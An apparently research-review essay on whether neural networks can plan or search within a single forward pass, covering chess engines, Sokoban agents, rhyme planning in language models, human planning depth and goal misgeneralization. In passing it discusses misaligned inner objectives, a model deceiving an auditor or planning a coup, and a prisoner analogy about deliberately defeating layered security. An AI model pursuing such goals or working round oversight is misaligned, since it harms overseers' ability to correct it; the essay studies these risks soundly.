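The 46.7% comes from a version that also trained without deep search, so it had learned less, and that took its actions straight from its policy in the test. The figure therefore doesn't measure the strength of a player that looks one step ahead with MuZero's normal evaluation. The 90.3% is more relevant to the depth objection because it comes from a network that learned with the help of search and was then tested without it.

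Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents with the search capped at one, two, three or five steps, or left unlimited, while keeping the number of simulated situations the same. They then tested the resulting policies without any search. In most tasks the cap made little difference, and two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search still helped in those two games, in Ms. Pacman and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum, but it worsened results in the simplified Pacman.

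A two-step search can achieve this much because training repeats it. Each search scores its end points with an evaluation that earlier rounds of training have improved, so with each round the evaluation reflects consequences a little further ahead.

Search mattered less once training was over. Using it in the final test added 7.4 percentage points in a comparison that left out Go. Only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, the typical result was slightly worse than at MuZero's normal setting, possibly because errors in the model accumulated. They suspect that many popular test tasks don't require much planning, which limits how far these results generalize.

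In another experiment, they replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of following the policy's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even when they gave the system a perfect simulator. The evaluation seems to have been unreliable in situations the policy would rarely reach, and a search that examines every action and picks the highest score will tend to pick overestimates. An evaluation that works well in ordinary play may therefore be too inaccurate for planning unless a good policy limits the search to familiar situations.

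### Chess with and without search

Chess demands more planning than most of these tasks, and researchers can run the same chess network with and without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) included two such programs in a tournament: AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The numbers are Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

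| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The value-only players in the middle column do search, but only one move deep. A value network only scores positions, so these players try every legal move, evaluate each resulting position and choose the move that leads to the best one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the same method as "emulating a search of depth 1".

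One move of look-ahead gained AlphaZero 215 points and Leela 126. The full search gained them another 478 and 440, so deeper search clearly helps in chess. But Leela's better network made up for nearly all of the missing search, since Leela looking one move ahead was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

The table is an imperfect test of depth. The left and middle columns also differ in which of the program's outputs chooses the move, and training may have made one output better than the other. The value-only player also evaluates about 30 positions per move instead of one. In the right-hand column, 400 simulations don't correspond to any fixed depth, because tree search follows some lines much further than others. Even the policy network may look ahead to some extent, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's layers.

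Looking one move ahead adds little if the policy is already good. Monroe and Chalmers made the same comparison with a stronger network of their own. Its rating was 2347 when it used its policy alone and 2385 when it looked one move ahead, a gain of 38 points for about 20 times the computation.

A cleaner test keeps the network fixed and changes only the amount of search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, did this with a small network of 6.3 million parameters. It rated 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first hundred searches added about 800 points, while the last tenfold increase added 137. (Braun measured these ratings against fixed versions of the chess program Stockfish, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

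This is good evidence for the depth objection, because a single pass of this network is far weaker than the same network with a search program around it. But it doesn't show how strong a single pass can be. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer Leela network with only 15 layers. It reports that the network plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, and that with one pass per move it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

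Better networks also help programs that search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's strength, whereas a major release of a chess program rarely gains more than 50.

A shallow network also needs enough layers to compute a good evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues tested small transformers that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. On a set of chess puzzles, the network with two layers solved 55% and the one with four solved 41%, while those with eight, sixteen and thirty-two layers solved 80%, 81% and 80%. So serial depth mattered up to about eight layers, and adding more made almost no difference to how well these networks judged chess moves.

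### How far ahead people plan

Humans are the usual example of agents that pursue distant goals, and in games they don't look very far ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four in a row on a 4×9 board. They built a model of a human player that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a line, and repeatedly extends the most promising line of play. It also overlooks features at random, as people do. They then adjusted the model to best predict each person's moves.

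The best-fitting planning depth was four to six moves, and depth increased with practice. Over five sessions, 30 players improved by about 90 rating points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found no improvement in how well these players weighed the features of a position.

The estimate depends on the model. Its random errors add up along each line of play, so it plans the first few moves concretely and later ones more loosely. A version that stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change gave lower depth estimates. The model is also incomplete. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained a neural network on millions of games, and it predicted people's moves better than the planning model did.

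People new to a game seem to look ahead even less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 121 board games and tested more than a thousand people on them. Their model of a beginner looks one step ahead and scores each possible move by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It usually picks one of the better moves. They compared it with an expert model that searches to a depth of about five, as in the four-in-a-row research.

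In 1,808 games between first-time players, the one-step model predicted moves better overall than the expert model, and it explained the largest share of moves in 37 of 41 games. A person can also use the one-step model to imagine a whole game by simulating one short-sighted move after another, which Collins and colleagues call "fast and flat" simulation. About six simulated games were enough to match people's judgments of whether a new game would be fair. The one-step model worked less well for unusual rules, such as games where completing a line loses, and deeper models caught up with it late in the game. All the games involved placing pieces on a grid, so people already had some idea of what a good position looked like.

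People look further ahead when they have to. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave 65 people puzzles in which they had to collect every gem on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Always going to the nearest gem works in some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to consider up to eight gems at once. On their first attempts, people tended to plan as far ahead as each puzzle required.

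In the puzzles of Eluchans and colleagues, a simulated planner that looked less far ahead than a puzzle required could not solve it. These planners could not evaluate the end point of a path. They just took the shortest path to the next few gems. A planner that could recognize a dead end when it reached the first gem would have needed less look-ahead. The puzzles therefore show how much depth a planner needs without such judgment, not that some problems need depth regardless of it.

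Top chess players look ahead a similar number of moves. Eluchans and colleagues review older research that found an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves, although one analysis found 13.8 for grandmasters. So planning only a few moves ahead can produce very skilled behavior when the player has a good sense of which positions are promising.

Human planning only partly answers the depth objection. A person who looks five moves ahead may examine many positions one after another, over several seconds or minutes, and can return to an earlier line after abandoning a later one. A transformer would have to do the equivalent in parallel within one pass. Human planning is therefore evidence that the chain of imagined moves can be short, but not that the whole computation can be.

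### Where good evaluations come from

One could reply that the chess networks still depend on deep search, because it was done during training. AlphaZero and Leela learned from games in which they searched before every move. Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish, which would have taken one processor about 24 years to produce. In Braun's training run, the network learned to imitate choices that came from an estimated 100 billion simulations.

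All of this is true, but the objection as stated still fails. The argument was that a forward pass has too few steps to contain a dangerous search, but nothing limits the number of steps in training. A person who loses to a 15-layer chess network has still lost, even though the network didn't search during the game. Similarly, a model pursuing an unsafe objective wouldn't need to search at run time to be dangerous, at least in situations similar enough to its training for its evaluation to remain accurate.

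The reply is stronger as a claim about which evaluations training can produce. Chess has exact rules, a clear result and as many practice games as a computer can generate. No equivalent of Stockfish exists for running a company or deceiving an auditor. If only deep search could produce good evaluations, a language model might never learn to evaluate well the kinds of plans that worry safety researchers.

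An evaluation that accounts for distant rewards can also come from learning, without deep search. The robots in Sikchi and colleagues' research plan with an evaluation that they learn from experience. After each action, the learning algorithm moves its estimate of the previous situation's value towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation. In a corridor of ten steps with a reward at the end, only the last step gains any value on the first trip. The step before it gains value on the second trip, and after ten trips the value has reached the entrance. The algorithm has linked the entrance to the reward over ten rounds of learning, without ever looking ten steps ahead.

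Learning without deep search can be much less effective than learning from it. A version of MuZero trained without deep search reached about half of the full system's score, while a version trained with it reached 90%. It is therefore uncertain how good an evaluation a model could learn for long, open-ended tasks, and the quality depends far more on the training than on the number of layers.

A widely believed conjecture holds that shallow circuits cannot solve every planning problem. If it is true, every shallow network must evaluate some problems incorrectly, however long it trains. A shallow network that evaluated every problem exactly could find the best plan by comparing the available actions, which takes only a few more steps, and this would contradict the conjecture.

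We can't infer from the conjecture how large those errors are in problems that matter. In chess, the best network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that supplied its training data, and they could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap. Against humans in fast online games, the same network was rated 2895, which is grandmaster level.

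## Do trained networks look ahead within a single pass?

Leela's policy network plays strong chess with one forward pass per move. It may have stored enough patterns to choose good moves without computing future ones, or its layers may compute what comes next. Researchers have tried to find out which by reading and altering its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They have done the same with networks that solve box-pushing puzzles and with language models that write verse.

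### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without the search program it normally runs with. The network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token. Each square has its own activations in every layer, so researchers can change what the network has stored about one square without changing the rest.

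To find positions in which looking ahead would help, they started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. (They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second.) They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns were probably enough for those. They also discarded the puzzles Leela got wrong, since they had no reason to expect a network that had missed the right continuation to represent it internally. This left about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set.

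In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. Once the pawn has moved, White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The first move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't consider the third.

Their main method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. They run the network on the puzzle and record the probability, p, that it gives to the right move.
2. They make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece. They choose a change that has a large effect on Leela's preferred move and little effect on the weaker network's. Then they run Leela on the altered board.
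3. They run Leela on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. They measure how far the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), have fallen.

A large fall means that the square held information the network needed at that layer. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land. Those largest effects averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square stood out in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the last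 ones.

Information about the third move then has to reach the first move's square. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between tokens, which in this case are squares. Of Leela's 360 heads, one in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the entry that lets the first move's square take information from the third's. This lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

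Other heads follow the movements of a particular type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they could block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 but keep the link that represents the rook's move to h4. The network could then still represent the move, but not what the rook would attack from there. Such blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

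A probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations, identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so this result would be weak evidence on its own. The interventions are better evidence that Leela's choice depends on what it stores about the third move.

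The effects were large on average but inconsistent. In the AXRP episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect even after the filtering. The filtering also favored sacrifices like the one on g6. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the full collection. The results were weaker when the two squares differed. In the comments on the accompanying blog post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner says the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

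*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It studies how the largest chess network from Ruoss and colleagues represents pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king. Patching in the direction that marks a pin changed the network's evaluation of positions, but a direction for a broader concept, used as a placebo, changed it more. The recommended move rarely changed. This problem affects Jenner and colleagues' results less, because they measured the probability of the move itself and compared the third move's square with all the others. A move whose probability drops from 50% to 13% will usually no longer be the network's first choice.

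### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025) ran similar tests on the same network with longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, including about 2,200 puzzles with seven moves (four by the player and three by the opponent). In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's square affected Leela's choice. A probe found the seventh move's square more often than a probe on a random network did, but its accuracy was low. Cruz thinks seven moves is near Leela's limit.

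The mechanism also varied with which moves in the puzzle landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Leela's look-ahead is therefore probably a collection of specialized mechanisms, since a general search procedure wouldn't need different parts depending on whether two moves share a square.

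Whether a plan works depends on the opponent's reply, so it is also surprising that patching the square of the opponent's move had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. Probes could still decode these replies to some extent. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of their puzzles.

This evidence concerns look-ahead along a single line, but search also compares lines, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for that. A network could look ahead without comparing lines, by following one promising line and, if it failed, falling back on a move that generally looks safe. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and describes an informal test on a few puzzles with two different ways to start a checkmate. Interfering with one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with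 both made it drop, as it should if either route was enough to win. Cruz tested alternative lines more systematically, on 609 puzzles, and found that altering the squares that mattered to one line often made Leela choose the other.

The newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also seems to process different moves separately. Its activations break down into features that people can often interpret, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". The researchers listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, and the two lists overlapped by only 7% on average. When the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by only about 2%.

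A small search tree could fit into one pass through this kind of parallel processing. But Leela's output stage scores each move using only the piece's starting and landing squares, so the network would tend to compute separate moves separately whether or not it predicted their consequences. There is some evidence that Leela compares lines of play, but it is weaker than the evidence that it represents future moves.

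### Calculation or multi-move patterns?

A commenter under Jenner's post suggested instead that Leela has learned to recognize patterns that span several moves. It might have learned that a knight move to g6 often works when the enemy king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would also have learned exceptions, such as that the move fails if a black bishop can drop back and block the rook. Patching h4 would also harm a network that relied on such patterns, since this one holds only if the rook can use h4. A combination that never occurred in training could distinguish the two explanations, because only a network that follows the moves and assesses the resulting position could solve it.

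The same critic later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which their authors usually design to be hard to guess. From 193,704 problems, the critic kept the 1,895 that used ordinary rules and had exactly one winning move. About two thirds were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves, counted in the usual way, with one turn by each player making a move. Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but not in the way a calculating player would:

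- It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although a person who has to calculate finds deeper mates harder.
- When it found the first move of a mate, it put its chance of winning at around 40%, however long the mate was. When it missed the move, the figure was around 30%.

A player who had seen the checkmate would be almost certain of winning. But in the puzzles Leela solved, its estimate of White's chance of winning fell to about zero when White was far enough behind in pieces, even though White had a forced win. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't explain a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but accepted that it might contribute occasionally.

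Jenner replied that these problems were too hard to be a good test. In many of them, Leela probably chose the first move because it looked natural, without computing why it won, so its estimate would not have risen. Jenner and colleagues had guarded against lucky guesses by removing every puzzle that the weaker network got right. The critic had considered the same filter, but expected people to object that it would select exactly the problems such networks are bad at.

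By the end of the exchange, they agreed on much. Jenner found it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. They still disagree about whether the two explanations are different in kind. The critic thinks a network that learns to search should reach a point after which it needs less stored knowledge, as small networks do on toy problems, and that Leela never reached it. Jenner sees a continuum from specific rules to general procedures, and would put Leela somewhere in the middle. A rule might cover a rook checkmate on one square, on any square of a file, or any rook checkmate at all, and with enough steps like these it becomes a general procedure.

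The critic also proposed an experiment that might distinguish the two. A network would learn both to choose moves and to recognize forced checkmates, with one tactical theme removed from the checkmate examples but kept in the examples of good moves. A network that looks ahead could follow its own chosen moves to the end and recognize the checkmate there. Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the theme was and how much computation the two tasks shared.

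The 40% figure is good evidence that Leela seldom follows a composed mate to its end. It doesn't explain why, across many different positions, attention heads that match the movements of one type of piece matter so much when that piece makes the third move. This looks more like a shared mechanism than a long list of separate exceptions. But the critic's explanation hardly strengthens the depth objection. If Leela relies on multi-move patterns, it is a case of amortized optimization, and it still chooses, in one pass, moves whose benefits come only later.

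### Right moves that the network discards

Look-ahead can also find the right move without the network playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each of Leela's layers into the network's output stage, which shows the move Leela would choose if it stopped at that layer. In some puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer, but later layers replaced it. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

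The look-ahead itself seemed to work. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and the same entry in the same attention head carried information back to the first move. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The later layers, however, increasingly favored moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, while the early and middle layers favored attacking moves. Sandmann and colleagues found this by scoring the moves that each layer favored, using hand-written measures of king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move began a line with a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

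To test whether this shift caused the errors, they altered the activations in the next-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93% of its weight on average, so the training objective wasn't at fault. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that suits ordinary games and applied it where it was wrong. The layers responsible are still useful overall, since removing the last three lowers the network's rating from 2268 to 1117.

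A conventional chess program that finds a forced checkmate plays it. In Leela, the result of looking ahead is one influence on the choice of move, and learned preferences can outweigh it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position in which White's queen can give checkmate at once. The network gave that move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. When the researchers removed a White pawn that was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 92%. An exact search one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

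This makes it harder to judge a network by either its internals or its behavior. Finding look-ahead inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will act on the results. And a network that gives a wrong answer may have computed the right one, and a small internal change or an unfamiliar situation could lead it to give that answer instead.

### Planning routes in Sokoban

Nobody has fully described the algorithm behind Leela's look-ahead. Two groups have come much closer to doing so for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

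Both groups studied a recurrent design with three layers. The network runs through these layers three times before each move, which makes nine layers in sequence. Unlike Leela, it also keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together the readings formed a map of arrows from boxes to targets. The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, on several routes at once, and they changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves at the start, its plans became more accurate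 and it solved more of the harder levels.

Bush and colleagues could also change the network's plan. In one set of levels, the network could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They made it take the long route in up to 98.8% of trials by adding the probes' learned directions to its activations. In similar levels where it had to choose a route for a box, they succeeded in up to 80.6% of trials. Random changes of similar size to the same layer worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. Jenner says in his interview with Filan that his group has no comparable result for chess. They could spoil Leela's best move, but they could not use the probe to make it play a different move of their choosing.

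Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network stores its plan in a set of grids with one number for each square of the board. A high number in one of the "right" grids means a box on that square will go right. Certain weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it so that another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

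When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory of these grids at each step, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the remaining grids lowered it by 10.5%. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10×10 boards solved a level on a 40×40 board. A collection of memorized patterns would be unlikely to extend to a much larger board in this way.

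This is planning by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't show that one pass is enough, because the network can keep improving its plan over several moves. Bush and colleagues therefore also examined a network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Its plans for the boxes became more accurate with each block up to about the tenth, and its plans for the player's route up to about the sixteenth. Changing the plans changed the network's behavior, most reliably when the change was made in the first block. The network had a working plan by the tenth block in only two of the four levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate.

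They call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, it is a counterexample to the claim that a fixed stack of layers can't refine a plan step by step. But Sokoban is an easy case, because the network has room to represent each of the board's 64 squares separately, and what happens on a square depends only on its neighbors.

### Planning a word ahead

A language model has no board on which to look for future moves, so researchers look for future words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding such a word with a probe is not enough. A probe could predict the later output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting requires no plan. They say that a model plans when it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

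- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later on.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for the word.

Their simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. In a similar test, some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

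Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model chose the article. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Raising them to five times their normal strength made the models much better at it, even the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had often failed. The model represents the planned word in the same forward pass that chooses the article, so it looks ahead within a single pass, but only by one word.

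Rhyme requires planning over a longer distance. In a 2025 study that Hanna and Ameisen build on, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model had a feature for "rabbit" that influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Altering such features changed both the last word and the rest of the line. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

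The Qwen models mostly met only the first condition. They stored the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed this stored sound, the 14-billion model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the correct rhyme without interference. But the model did not choose the earlier words in the line to prepare for the rhyme. With the changed sound still in place, it was as likely to end its original second line with the new rhyme as to end the line it had written after the change that way. Hanna and Ameisen found only a few signs of shorter plans, such as features for "night" that led the larger models to write "in the night".

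*What's the plan?* (2026), which also looks for both forward and backward planning, reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest is far below the 14 billion parameters at which Qwen-3 reliably passed the article test, perhaps because the tests differ. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether transplanting the internal state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme. A model could pass that test with forward planning alone, so the size at which planning seems to begin depends partly on what researchers count as planning.

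In Hanna and Ameisen's results, both abilities improved with model size, and forward planning appeared first. They suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because it always supplies the correct earlier words. If the model wrongly predicts "a", it never has to continue from that mistake, as it would in reinforcement learning on its own output. A 14-billion-parameter model is also small compared with today's frontier systems, so the scarcity of long plans in Qwen-3 is poor evidence about what those systems can do.

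### Do these networks have objectives?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their Sokoban network is an inner optimizer, and that this settles whether such agents can exist. The network builds several routes and chooses between them, using the strength of each path as a learned evaluation. This evaluation differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step, because path strength doesn't reflect length at all. The network usually takes the shorter route only because paths grow one square at a time and shorter ones connect first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

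The Sokoban network fits the 2019 definition better than Leela or Qwen does, because it clearly generates alternatives and selects one. It is more doubtful whether it has an explicit objective. Its paths lead to targets because its weights detect target squares and start paths beside them. The experiments altered its routes and extended its range, but the network could have produced the same results without a goal that would carry over to any task other than Sokoban.

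Jenner's post uses the term "goal slot" for the kind of objective that safety researchers usually have in mind. An ordinary chess program has one, because its programmer can replace the rule for scoring positions with one that rewards losing, and the same search will then look for ways to lose. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains a search that anyone could redirect like this. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and it might not represent the aim of winning anywhere. Jenner adds that the findings so far cannot show whether Leela is trying to win or is pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning. The same uncertainty applies to the maze agent and the red doors.

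The language models fit the definition less closely. A feature for "accountant" represents a word the model is about to write. Hanna and Ameisen did not find that the model compares several possible sentences or has an objective for ranking them.

One commenter thought the missing objective might not matter much for safety. If a network's present choice depends on specific future actions, researchers could look for those actions and find out whether it was planning a coup, even if it stored no explicit goal. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might be less important here than the post had suggested, but doubted that the methods would transfer easily. In chess, researchers know the rules and can check the best line with a stronger program. With an AI system acting in the real world, they might not have a single example where they knew for certain why it acted as it did.

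## Can a system pursue a goal without searching?

The depth objection assumes that a dangerous system has to search. Matthew Barnett challenged this assumption in two essays, and Evan Hubinger was among those who replied.

### A lander that follows red ground

One of Barnett's examples is a neural network that learns to land a simulated spacecraft. The landing pad lies between two flags, but in every training run it is also red. The network might learn these rules:

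- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If the red ground is to the right, do the reverse.
- If the red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

The lander never generates or compares plans. If someone paints the pad blue and there is a red crater nearby, the lander will steer skillfully into the crater. Barnett points out that the lander located the red ground correctly, and that learning more about the world wouldn't correct its behavior. Both points count against calling this a mistake about where the pad is. We could equally say that the lander's goal is to land on red.

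Hubinger accepted that simple examples like this exist. He thought, though he was unsure, that a system would need optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics work just as well.

Barnett answered by imagining the same kind of system with much more powerful routines, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". Some of these would search, but they would do exactly what the outer rules called for. The fault would lie in the outer rules, which choose a routine based on the wrong feature of the situation.

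Hubinger replied that this is still an optimizer, with an objective that depends on the situation. Barnett thought this stretched the word "optimizer" too far. If someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, it's more natural to say they are following an instruction than maximizing the chance of "being a doctor after heads and a lawyer after tails". Similarly, saying that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display adds nothing to what we can learn from the code. Hubinger thought researchers could still find and read such an objective inside a network. He worried more about objectives that keep changing in response to the system's own optimization, as human goals seem to.

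The depth objection can still apply to the version with powerful routines. If the harm comes from routines that search, those routines also need serial steps, and one forward pass may not allow enough of them. Barnett's lander shows that a system can aim at the wrong thing without searching, but not that it could do much damage that way.

### Do people search?

Barnett also argues that people are dangerous even though they fit the search-based definition poorly. Barnett estimates that a person making a decision usually considers at most three or four options, so heuristics do most of the selection before any comparison begins. Barnett also doubts that the brain scores those options against an explicit objective, meaning one that somebody could easily extract from the brain.

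One commenter said the September 11 attackers surely compared plans for reaching their objective. Barnett agreed that some deliberation fits the definition, such as listing possible actions and their drawbacks, then choosing the action with the smallest drawbacks. But he said most human action is more like walking around, finding food or doing a job.

Another commenter described three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol would walk through an open door but never looks for one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards and thinking about how to break out. The prison's architect still has to treat Bob like Alice. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time, all five will fail by chance only once in 100,000 tries. This is good enough for Carol, but Bob will look for a way to make all five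 fail together.

This is a good reply to the argument from humans. People do many of their most dangerous things after some deliberate planning, even if planning takes up little of their day. So humans are weak evidence that a dangerous system doesn't need search. But the example also gives little support to the depth objection, because Bob needs only half an hour of hard thinking each night, and a language model could do something similar in a written chain of thought.

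One of Hubinger's co-authors separated two claims that the 2019 paper had combined: that trained models are well described as optimizers, and that a model's goals can differ from the criterion by which training selected it. The co-author was happy to drop the first and keep the second. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the issue with Barnett, pointed out that the definition of an optimizer affects which solutions people try. Someone who takes it literally might try to make a network safe by finding the objective in its weights, which would fail for a risky system that doesn't store one.

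### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers now call the lander's kind of failure goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the model keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play simple video games by trial and error. The agents' networks were feedforward, so information passed through the layers only once. They chose each action from the current image alone, so they couldn't refine a plan over several moves as the recurrent Sokoban network does.

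| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end of the level |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem (89% of the time) |
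| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests, in which the agent earns a reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version with 3 keys and 10 chests in one kind of level and 10 keys and 3 chests in the other. When keys are scarce, every key opens a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests. In levels with 10 keys, seven are worthless, and collecting them delays the reward.

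Langosco and colleagues' agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This looks more like following the rule "go towards keys" than planning to own as many as possible, since a good planner would not try to collect the same keys again.

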